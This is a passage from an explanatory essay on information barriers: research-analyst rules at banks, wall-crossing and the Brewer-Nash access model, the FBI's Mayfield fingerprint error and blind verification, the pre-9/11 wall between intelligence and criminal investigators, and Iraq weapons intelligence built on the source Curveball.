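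The banks' best argument was that the restrictions applied even to harmless contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) gives the example of a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. The claim that the settlement reduced the amount of research is weaker. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Uyeda says it is no coincidence that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004, especially on smaller companies. But Uyeda also mentions European rules that affect American research, and Cook attributes the decline to several factors.

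The remaining rule, FINRA Rule 2241, may change too. FINRA's regulatory agenda for October 2026 includes streamlining its research rules, but lists no pending proposal to amend this one. Any revision would have to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts bankers' control over analysts' supervision and pay.

### Watch lists, restricted lists and wall-crossing

The barrier that keeps secrets from traders is separate and older. Suppose a bank is advising a furniture maker on a takeover. The shares trade at £4, and the buyer will offer £5. Only the deal team can open the files, and other employees' passes don't open the doors to its floor.

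The compliance department can see both sides of the barrier. It adds the furniture maker to a *watch list*, which it keeps secret from the traders, and monitors their trades while they carry on as usual. If one of them buys 200,000 of the company's shares the day after the bankers meet the buyer, compliance asks why. Compliance shows staff a second list, the *restricted list*, of shares they may not trade or publish research on. This prevents misuse more directly, but adding the furniture maker too early would suggest that a deal was coming.

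Sometimes the deal team needs help from someone on the other side of the barrier, such as an analyst who knows the furniture industry. Compliance can then approve a *wall-crossing*, which lets her learn the confidential information on the condition that she doesn't trade the company's shares or publish research on it until the information is public or out of date. She has to accept this condition before she hears the company's name, because she can't unlearn it afterwards. Banks do the same with outside investors when they want to gauge demand for a share sale before announcing it.

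Wall-crossing restricts what a person may do with information she already has, so it helps prevent misuse but not bias. It can also reveal the secret, because if an analyst who writes about a company every month suddenly stops, her readers may guess why.

American law gives banks a reason to maintain information barriers. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a bank accused of insider trading can defend itself by showing that the person who decided to trade did not know the inside information, and that the bank had reasonable policies to prevent trading on it. Without a barrier, a bank would find it hard to prove what its trader did not know.

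### The Brewer-Nash model

A barrier between departments doesn't help when one adviser works for two rival companies. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), the computer scientists David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the financial industry's practice into rules that a computer can enforce. "Chinese wall" is the older name for an information barrier.

The model sorts information into three levels. An *object* is a single item, such as a file, about one company. A *company dataset* contains all the objects about that company. A *conflict-of-interest class* contains the datasets of companies that compete with each other. Write C(o) for the company that object o concerns and K(o) for its conflict class. The rules are then:

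- **Read rule:** a person may read object o if, for every object p that she has already read, either C(p) = C(o) or K(p) ≠ K(o).
- **Write rule:** she may write to o if the read rule lets her read it and she has read no unsanitised object about any company other than C(o).

*Sanitised* information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, and everyone may read it.

Suppose the firm advises Northbank and Southbank, which compete, and an oil company, which is in a different class. Ann has read no files yet, so she can start with any of the three. If she reads a Northbank file, the read rule permanently bars her from Southbank's files but still lets her read the oil company's. Her colleague Ben reads Southbank's files and the oil company's, but neither he nor Ann has seen the secrets of two rivals.

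Without the write rule, Ann could copy Northbank's plan to cut its lending rates into a note on the oil company's borrowing, and Ben could then read it while advising Southbank. The rule stops Ann from writing to the oil company's files because she has read unsanitised information about Northbank. Once she has read the oil company's files, she can't write to Northbank's files either.

This makes the write rule awkward for real work, since anyone who reads about two companies can no longer write about either. In 1992, the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu proposed applying the rule to programs instead of people. Ann could then open one session for Northbank and another for the oil company, and write in both, while the computer stopped information from passing between them. But she would still remember Northbank's plans, and the firm would have to trust her not to retype them into the other session.

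The model also sets a minimum number of people the firm needs. No one may read about more than one company in a class, so covering four competing banks takes at least four people. In a small class, sanitised figures can still reveal a company's results. If Ann knows that Northbank made £40 million and sees that the two banks in the class averaged £50 million, she can work out that Southbank made £60 million.

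Brewer and Nash's rules keep a client's secrets from its rivals. They would not protect Blodget's independence, because an analyst who reads about only one internet company breaks neither rule, however much the bankers want that company's business.

### Do secrets reach the traders?

Studies disagree on whether information leaks through banks' barriers. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber combined German supervisors' records of individual trades with a register of bank loans to examine how banks traded, for their own profit, in the shares of companies they lent to. In the two weeks before good news about a borrower, its main lenders tended to build up positions that would gain from it, and before bad news they did the opposite. They closed these positions soon after the news.

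The pattern held even for unscheduled events. It was stronger where a lender was likely to have private information, and expertise in the borrower or its industry did not explain it. This is strong evidence that banks use information from lending in their trading, but it doesn't show how. A loan officer might have tipped off a trader, or a manager who oversaw both departments might have steered the trading without mentioning the loan.

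Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, reached a different conclusion. Using American data that identified the brokerage handling each trade, they tested whether banks and their clients traded ahead of takeovers and earnings announcements at companies the banks had advised, lent to or helped to sell shares. They found little sign of this and suggested that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others can trace.

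Both results may be right, since the countries, records and traders differ. A client tipped off by one bank can also trade through another, and a test based on brokerages may miss that trade. Rare leaks are also hard to detect in averages. If traders bought an extra 100,000 shares before 2% of takeovers, the average would rise by only 2,000 shares per takeover, which could easily go unnoticed in ordinary trading.

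A third study, *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011), is closer to the German result. It found that after investment institutions helped renegotiate a company's loan, their trades in its shares beat other managers' by about 5.4% a year. These institutions were often both lender and shareholder, so barriers between departments may need as much attention at investment funds as at banks.

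### Secrets, pressure and what the analyst loses

The barrier prevents misuse of information by keeping traders from learning about the £5 offer. It also protects an analyst's judgement by keeping her from learning that her bank hopes to earn £20 million from the furniture maker. This protection of her judgement is only partial, because FINRA requires her report to disclose whether her firm has earned banking fees from the company in the past 12 months, so she can hardly be unaware of the relationship. When the company is a past or present client, her independence depends mostly on who sets her pay and who can punish her.

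Disclosing conflicts of interest can conflict with keeping future deals secret. A report should normally disclose that the bank expects banking fees from the company in the next three months, but FINRA waives this requirement if disclosure would reveal a secret transaction. Investors then don't learn about a conflict that may be large. The waiver does less harm if the analyst doesn't know about the deal either, because the expected fee can't influence her report.

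Her ignorance can harm the bank's customers. Suppose the bankers learn that the furniture maker is about to miss a debt payment. The analyst, working from public accounts, may go on recommending the shares to those customers. Barriers between government agencies can similarly keep vital facts from investigators, but an analyst's readers are at least no worse informed than other investors. If the bank corrected her report, it would be giving its customers inside information.

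Analysts' research became less biased after the settlement, but not clearly more useful. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they remained reluctant to issue negative ratings. Share prices reacted less to recommendations overall. Analysts' loss of contact with bankers may partly explain this, but many firms had also moved from five rating grades to three, and a coarser scale gives investors less information even if the analyst knows as much as before.

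## The Mayfield fingerprint error, 2004: verifiers who knew the first answer

In March 2004, the FBI Laboratory matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had no connection with the attack. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed outside expert accepted the match. All three looked at the prints after somebody else had declared a match, though unlike the analysts at the investment banks, they did not earn more for a particular answer.

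The fullest account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The investigators put much of the blame on examiners who read features of Mayfield's finger into an unclear print. They did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, although many people now cite the case as an argument for blinding.

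### From a plastic bag to an arrest

The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI digital images of several fingerprints, including one from the bag. Examiners call a print left on an object a *latent* print. Latent prints are often partial or smudged, unlike the *known* prints that police take with ink.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the fingerprint unit, marked features of the latent print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of up to 20 similar prints. Mayfield's print was fourth on one list. Police had arrested him as a teenager on a charge that did not lead to a conviction. Green decided that Mayfield's print matched the latent print before he knew Mayfield's name.

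FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew that a colleague had already found a match, and he confirmed it on 19 March. Wieners also agreed, without fully examining the prints himself. The upper left of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly.

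FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that linked him to the bombings.

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the laboratory told agents it was "absolutely confident" in the match, though it had not asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Wieners flew to Madrid the following week to explain the FBI's position. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities but also several differences, including in the upper left of the print, and they agreed to look again.

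The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. On 19 May, the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, testified that the print was Mayfield's. That day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day. On 24 May, the FBI withdrew its identification and declared the print useless for identifying anyone, but in July it too identified the print as Daoud's.

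### Features that were not there

The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. Examiners compare *points*, the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and ten points in the latent print were in similar positions in both men's known prints. A computer search makes such coincidences more likely, because it picks out the closest prints among millions even if the right person is not in the database.

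Green then began to reason backwards from Mayfield's print to the latent one. He listed 15 matching points. The Inspector General's investigators later checked the list against Daoud's prints and found that five of the points did not exist. Of the other ten, Green had correctly classified only three as ridge endings or splits.

His coding for the computer search, which he did before he saw Mayfield's print, gives some idea of how this happened. He had coded six of the 15 points, including none of the five that did not exist. After comparing the prints, he changed the type of four of the six, three of them from right to wrong. He coded only selected features for the search, so he may have noticed more than six. The changes of type are harder to explain this way, because he was still looking at the same latent print.

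The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, none of which corresponded to Daoud's finger. Under FBI rules, a single unexplained difference ruled out a match, but the examiners found an explanation for every difference. Although each explanation was plausible by itself, if five independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

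Mayfield's religion did not affect the original match, because the examiners didn't know it. By the time the Spanish police disagreed, the examiners knew his religion and his links to terrorism suspects. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, though the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

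### Did knowing the first answer matter?

Several members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the verification. The Inspector General's investigators were less sure. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning. Colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him. Above all, Moses had reached the same conclusion, and he had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague.

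That last argument addresses loyalty but not anchoring. The court had asked Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he presumably knew what it was. His agreement might mean the prints were confusing enough to mislead anyone, or that he too had the answer in mind when he looked. Nobody can tell which, because no one at the FBI or in court compared the prints without knowing about the match.

Some evidence suggests that the FBI's verification was weak. Wieners said his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that in about three years as unit chief, he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were very careful or because the verifiers were reluctant to disagree.

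The Spanish examiners, however, knew the FBI's answer and still rejected it. They also knew about the case. The other suspects were local Moroccans, and Spanish officials had found it odd that an American's print had turned up. This knowledge may have made the Spanish examiners more willing to doubt a match, just as what the FBI examiners knew about Mayfield made them less willing.

### Experiments on fingerprint examiners

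Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that they had matched in their own earlier casework. The researchers falsely told each expert that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. According to The Psychologist, only one expert still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

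Four out of five is a striking result, but the sample is tiny. A 95% confidence interval for the share of examiners who would change their answers runs from 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no control group, and examiners sometimes change their answers without any prompting. In a 2012 study, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners repeated about 89% of their identifications when they saw the same prints months later. If each of the five had an 11% chance of changing his answer anyway, the probability of at least four changes would be less than one in a thousand. If the prints were difficult enough to raise each examiner's chance to 50%, that probability would be 19%.

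The false story also pushed the examiners towards rejecting a match, whereas Mayfield's examiners wrongly accepted one. The experiment is good evidence that context can change an expert's answer, but it doesn't measure how often context produces a false identification.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim came closer to Massey's situation in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (2009). They divided fingerprint specialists into three groups. The control group received no context, the low-bias group received a report that suggested conclusions, and the high-bias group heard the conclusions from an internationally recognised expert who pretended that the case was his own. People without any training later took part in a similar experiment.

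The suggestions affected the novices more, and wrong ones tended to lead them into errors. Specialists in the biased groups gave fewer definite answers than those in the control group, and fewer wrong ones. They seem to have become more cautious, perhaps because a famous name and a ready-made conclusion made them suspect a trick, which a verifier in real casework has no particular reason to do.

A study of this size can detect a large shift in how willing experts are to commit to a conclusion, but not a change in the rate of rare mistakes. Suppose context triples the rate of false identifications, from one in 1,000 comparisons to three. With 300 comparisons in each group, the researchers would expect 0.3 errors without context and 0.9 with it, so they might easily see none in either group.

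Context may also affect the earlier decision about whether a latent print is clear enough to use. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more inclined to judge a latent print usable when they saw it beside a known print, even though the known print came from a different finger. This supports examining the latent print alone first, whether or not a colleague has already given an opinion.

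### Larger numbers from clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding in many more cases. In a clinical trial, an assessor judges whether each patient has improved, and an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may rate their improvement more favourably. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes, so that they could compare the two.

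Their 2012 review covered 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. In a 2013 review of 16 trials that used rating scales, they exaggerated it by 68%, with a wide confidence interval of 14% to 230%.

The assessors could produce this bias by disagreeing about only a few patients. Suppose that 50 of 100 treated patients improve, compared with 40 of 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio is 1.5. If an unblinded assessor counts three more treated patients as improved and three fewer untreated ones, the odds ratio rises to 1.9, although only 3% of the assessments have changed. A high rate of agreement between two checkers can therefore hide a serious bias if the disagreements all favour the same side.

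A larger study in 2020 by Moustgaard and colleagues makes the size of the effect less certain. They compared blinded trials with unblinded ones across 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in results, but other differences between the trials could have hidden an effect. Hróbjartsson's comparisons within trials avoid that problem, though researchers may be most likely to use both blinded and unblinded assessors where they already expect bias. Blinding probably matters a great deal for some judgements and very little for others, such as whether a patient has died.

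### How blind verification works

In *blind verification*, the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. A coordinator sends her images of both prints without marks or notes. She examines them, records her reasons and returns her conclusion. The coordinator then compares the two conclusions.

If a laboratory verifies only identifications, a verifier who receives two prints knows that an examiner has already matched them. An FBI review team proposed adding decoy prints to one verification in each case, with up to 10% of these packages containing no matching pair. The Inspector General objected that a verifier would know which package was the test and could take less care with the others. The investigators preferred to spread non-matching prints among all verifications and to have someone other than the first examiner choose them.

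Even then, a verifier who knows that 90% of the packages contain a match has a strong reason to expect one. A laboratory can weaken this expectation by also sending out prints that the first examiner excluded or could not decide about. This adds work, and non-matching prints that are similar enough to be a real test are hard to find.

The Inspector General suggested that when two examiners disagree, the prints should go to new examiners who start again. If a supervisor instead had the original two talk until one gave way, a verifier who was right to object could be persuaded to drop her objection.

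### Case managers and sequential unmasking

Blind verification hides a colleague's answer, but examiners can still be exposed to other information. *A Biased Opinion* lists case details, crime-scene images and the results of other forensic tests. A laboratory can put a *case manager* between the investigators and the examiner. The manager reads the whole file, decides which tests the laboratory should do, and passes on only what each examiner needs.

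A case manager would have made little difference to Green's first match, since Green knew only that the print came from the Madrid investigation. In April, a case manager could have helped more by giving the Spanish objections to a new examiner who knew nothing about Mayfield's religion or clients.

An intermediary can also fail to pass on useful information. Wieners had asked what surface the print was on and how the Spanish police had developed it. The answers reached FBI headquarters by 22 March, but apparently nobody forwarded them to the laboratory. The Inspector General did not think seeing the bag would necessarily have prevented the error. Still, examiners need a way to ask for missing facts, and the case manager should record what she withholds.

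In 2015, Dror and colleagues set out *linear sequential unmasking*, a more detailed form of sequential unmasking for forensic examiners, building on an earlier proposal for DNA analysis. For a fingerprint, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The examiner studies the latent print alone and decides whether it is clear enough to use.
2. She marks its features and records how confident she is in each.
3. Only then does she see the suspect's known print.
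4. She may revise her first findings, but only within limits, for example by changing only the features she had marked as uncertain. The original record stays in the file.

The limits exist because seeing a suspect's print may help an examiner notice a real ridge that she overlooked, or lead her to mistake a smudge for a ridge. If Green had worked under these limits, he would have had to defend any feature he added after seeing Mayfield's print.

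Revisions are so common that a complete ban would be impractical. In a 2015 study of 170 examiners, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners added or deleted points in 90% of their identifications after seeing the known print. The study included one false identification, in which the examiner had added almost all the matching points at that stage. A reviewer could look for this pattern only if the laboratory keeps the first set of marks.

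In a database search, an examiner may have to compare one latent print with 20 candidates. To save time, the Inspector General suggested that the examiner look quickly through the candidates, put aside any that looked promising, and then fully document the latent print. But by then she would already have seen the print that could mislead her. A laboratory with enough staff could avoid this by having someone else document the latent print.

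### What laboratories have done

The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield case. By 2011, when the Inspector General published a follow-up, examiners had to document a latent print before looking at a known one and record later changes separately. The FBI had also introduced blind verification for some cases, such as those that rested on a single print. Firearms examiners at the Netherlands Forensic Institute and handwriting examiners at Victoria Police in Australia have adopted systems for filtering case information.

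The best measured support for blind verification comes from a 2011 experiment in which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners. The examiners wrongly matched about 0.1% of the pairs that came from different fingers. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have caught all of these errors. It would also have caught most of the missed matches, which were much more common.

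However, there were only six false matches, and the Mayfield print misled four experienced examiners. Unusually similar fingerprints can mislead even examiners who work independently.

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its examiners by slipping invented cases into their ordinary work. Gardner and colleagues reported in 2021 that examiners made no false identifications in about two and a half years of these tests, which included 376 latent prints, though they did make other mistakes. The results are reassuring about the laboratory, but they don't show how much any one safeguard contributed. That is hard to measure in real casework because examiners seldom learn for certain who left a print.

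Examiners' confidence in themselves may also slow adoption. Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries in 2017. About 71% considered bias a concern in forensic science generally, but only 26% thought it affected their own judgements.

### Which facts are relevant to the task

In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science proposed a test for deciding which facts an examiner should receive. Information is *task-relevant* if a competent examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method. Under this test, an examiner should be told what surface held a fingerprint, because the surface affects how the ridges look, but should not be told the suspect's religion.

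Critics of strict blinding reply that context does not always lead to error and can be real evidence. The FBI found no record that Mayfield had recently travelled abroad, which was a good reason to doubt that he had touched a bag in Spain. The agents came close to ignoring this evidence because the laboratory had told them that the match was 100% certain. Their sworn statement to the court suggested that Mayfield might have travelled under a false name.

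Evidence from outside the print, such as a confession, should count only once, at a known point. Suppose the odds that a suspect left a print are initially 1 to 1,000. The print's features are 100 times likelier if he left it than if he did not, and he has also made a confession that is 20 times likelier if he left it. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 2 to 1. Now suppose the examiner hears about the confession and, without realising it, overstates the strength of the print by a factor of 20. The jury hears her opinion and then counts the confession again, which gives odds of 40 to 1. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) review evidence that confessions can distort how people see other evidence in this way. The jury can avoid counting the confession twice only if the examiner reports on the print alone.

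A verifier who doesn't know that a suspect came from a database search has one less source of bias, but also one less reason for caution. If one unrelated finger in 100 million looked as much like the latent print as Mayfield's did, a search of 470 million fingers would turn up nearly five such fingers. A laboratory could require stronger evidence for every match from a search, without telling the verifier which cases those are.

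Forensic pathologists have a more basic objection. They often have to decide whether a death was an accident or a homicide, and the body alone may not provide enough evidence. In 2021, Dror and colleagues gave 133 pathologists an invented case of a child's death. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics replied that who was looking after a child is legitimate evidence. The experiment changed the child's race and the carer together, so we cannot tell which affected the answers.

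Unlike a fingerprint examiner, a pathologist cannot leave all the context to a jury. But she could record what the body shows before learning who was looking after the child, and then explain how that fact changed her conclusion. A court that thought she had given that fact too much weight could go back to her first finding.

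## Before 11 September 2001: intelligence kept from investigators

Forensic laboratories hide some facts from examiners to protect their judgement, but intelligence agencies hide facts mainly to protect secrets, which can leave their own staff unable to judge the information they have. In the summer of 2001, the CIA knew that two al-Qaeda members had travelled to the United States or planned to. The FBI agents best placed to find them did not learn this until late August, when a colleague told them they could not join the search. On 11 September, the two men helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The main account is *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report.

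### Need to know in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, made compartmentalisation a policy. He writes in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), that each member understood his own part in the work, "that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves alone knew about the whole project. He said in a 1965 interview, held by the Nuclear Museum, that as far as he knew, even Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming president.

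Suppose a project divides 1,000 secret files evenly among ten compartments. A spy in one compartment can steal 100 files instead of 1,000. But if two files make sense only together, and the project has divided the files at random, there is about a 10% chance that anyone can read both. For three files, the chance is about 1%. A manager who knows which files belong together can do much better by putting them in the same compartment. Groves largely knew this because he was building a specific machine.

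His compartments limited what spies could steal but did not keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos laboratory, could give Soviet agents much less than Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, and supplied mostly rough sketches. Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A need-to-know rule could not keep that information from him, because he was helping to design the bomb and needed it for his work.

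Scientists complained that the policy slowed them down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly talks at which they could discuss each other's problems. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, later recalled that the policy had also created a safety risk at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that a far smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, and the plant was handling uranium in solution. Feynman also recalled that a group of technicians solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for, and nine in three months after he told them. He had just taken charge of the group, though, so knowing the purpose may not account for all of the improvement.

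Groves had reasons to put up with the complaints. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that the scientists' work was crucial but only one part of the project. Most of the workforce built and ran factories, and a pipefitter could do his job well without knowing how a bomb worked.

### What the 1995 rules were for

The FBI both investigates crimes and gathers intelligence on foreign spies and terrorists. In a criminal case, it needs evidence of a crime before a judge will let it search a home or tap a phone. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, it can instead ask a special court for a warrant by showing that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

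Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after revelations that the FBI had spied unlawfully on dissidents and politicians. Courts required the "primary purpose" of a FISA search to be foreign intelligence, so that investigators could not use intelligence warrants to get around the protections for criminal suspects. If prosecutors seemed to be directing a search, the FISA court could end it and a trial court could exclude the evidence. In 1994, the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often that Justice Department lawyers feared losing the case, but Ames pleaded guilty.

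In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued rules for contacts between the FBI and prosecutors. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study for the Commission's staff, explains that these rules prohibited little. They covered only information from the FBI's own intelligence investigations and did not limit what FBI agents could tell each other. Agents who found signs of a significant federal crime had to notify prosecutors, who could give some advice but not direct the investigation. A Justice Department official had proposed a "Chinese wall" between the FBI's intelligence and criminal agents, like the barriers inside banks, but Reno's rules did not include one.

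### Stricter in practice than on paper

Officials soon acted as if the rules were much tighter than they were. The Justice Department office that presented warrant requests to the FISA court took control of what went to prosecutors, a role Reno's rules had denied it. According to the 9/11 Commission, the office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it could not keep that control. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they could not share FISA information, and eventually any intelligence, with colleagues on criminal cases.

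Agents risked their careers by sharing too much but were unlikely to get into trouble for sharing too little. In 1997, a working group considered having Reno reissue the rules, but Grewe reports that it dropped the idea because the memo would amount to saying "And I really mean it this time." Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that officials were routinely ignoring the intent of the rules.

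Some later restrictions were real. From December 1999, no one could pass information from certain Bin Laden wiretaps to prosecutors, or to agents on related criminal cases, without the FISA court's permission. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also had to restrict some of its reports. It found sorting them too much trouble, so it marked every report related to Bin Laden with a warning not to share it with criminal investigators without permission. In November 2000, the court made everyone who saw its FISA material sign a form acknowledging the limits, which one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

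### How the information failed to reach New York

In January 2000, the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and knew he had an American visa. In March, it received a cable reporting that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put either man on the State Department's terrorist watchlist or tell the FBI about the visa.

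That October, al-Qaeda bombed an American warship, the USS Cole, and FBI agents in New York investigated. In January 2001, a joint FBI-CIA informant identified a man photographed in Kuala Lumpur as a leader of the bombing. The FBI agent at the interviews did not speak the informant's language, and his CIA colleague usually didn't translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not access. The 9/11 Commission treats this as an example of how people can fail to share information even when they are on good terms.

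On 11 June 2001, two FBI analysts and a CIA analyst visited the New York agents. One of the FBI analysts showed the agents three photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why the CIA had been following the people in them. She had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from an earlier case, but she did not mention the reports because they carried the warning. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the informant's identification. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers.

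Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July. In late August, an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the old cables and immediately saw why they mattered. Both men went on the watchlist on 24 August. Four days later, the analyst who had shown the photographs asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. An agent on the Cole case wanted to join the search. When she told him that the wall prevented it and that he should destroy his copy of her request, he replied that "someday someone will die".

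The analyst was wrong about the rules. The Cole investigator could have looked for Mihdhar as part of his case, and Grewe found that the analyst already had permission to give him the NSA information. The office instead assigned the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and that agent sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September.

The 9/11 Commission thought that a larger search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that it would have needed luck as well as skill. The FBI could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, which might have disrupted the plot.

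### Were the rules to blame?

John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time of the attacks, called the wall the "single greatest structural cause" of September 11 (Ashcroft, 2004, *Testimony of Attorney General John Ashcroft*). He released a 1995 memo by Jamie Gorelick, who had described its instructions as going "beyond what is legally required". Gorelick had been Reno's deputy and was now a member of the Commission. A senator complained in the Congressional Record (2004) that she had not testified in public.

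Grewe replies that Gorelick's memo covered only two cases, neither of which was still open in 2001. Reno's rules did not apply to the information about Mihdhar and Hazmi either, because it came from the CIA and the NSA, and the question was whether to share it with FBI agents, not prosecutors. Grewe also notes that Ashcroft's own deputy reaffirmed the rules in August 2001.

Grewe was working for a commission that included Gorelick, which is a reason for caution, but the earlier reviews had also found that officials were misreading the rules. She seems to be right about the text of the rules, but Ashcroft has a better case about the habits that grew up around them. That August, for example, FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, of planning a hijacking. No rule prohibited a criminal case, but FBI headquarters stopped them from opening one because it feared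 that the FISA court would then refuse an intelligence warrant.

The wall can't explain why the CIA analyst stayed silent in June, since none of his information carried the NSA's warning. He thought that sharing the information was not his job. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that changing the law may not solve the problem if the law did not cause it.

### Iraq: several reports and very few sources

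Compartments can also make weak evidence look strong. American intelligence agencies had at first said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they stated in a joint estimate that it had them. Investigators found none after the invasion. The Silberman-Robb commission, which President Bush set up, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reports.

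According to passages of the commission's report reproduced on the website 911plus, the change depended mainly on claims about mobile weapons laboratories from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany, and German intelligence officers would not let the CIA interview him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency passed on about 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable. A second source who described mobile facilities was also a fabricator. The commission found that daily briefings for senior officials repeated such claims so often that the claims seemed much better supported than they were.

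Suppose an analyst puts the odds that the laboratories exist at 1 to 10, and a report of one is four times as likely if they exist as if they don't. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If all three reports repeat the same man's story, the odds would rise only to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. An analyst who can't see where the reports came from can't tell which calculation to use.

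The people at the CIA who doubted Curveball and the people who knew how much the estimate depended on him were often in different parts of the agency. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know how heavily the estimate relied on him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that CIA officers told the commission they had warned the agency's director and his deputy, but neither man remembered it.

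The commission also found that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble, partly because Curveball's story fitted what they already believed. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes how two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. One of them had raised his doubts in 2003, too late to affect the estimate, but colleagues could still learn from his treatment that speaking up was risky.

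Britain had a clearer case of restricted access keeping evidence from experts. In September 2002, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) received a report on Iraqi weapons that officials used to justify the firm wording of a government dossier. Brian Jones, a defence intelligence specialist, and his staff had doubts about the dossier, but SIS did not show them the report because it wanted to protect the source. Lord Butler's review concluded that they were among the few people able to judge the report properly, according to extracts in the Iraq Inquiry. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, after the supposed original source denied supplying the information.

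Butler recommended finding ways to protect sources without keeping technical reports from the best experts. Jones could judge whether a description of a chemical process made sense without knowing the source's name, but he needed to know how the source could have learned about it. An agency can give each source a permanent code number, so that analysts can tell when two reports come from the same person without learning who he is.

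### Need to share, and the leaks that followed

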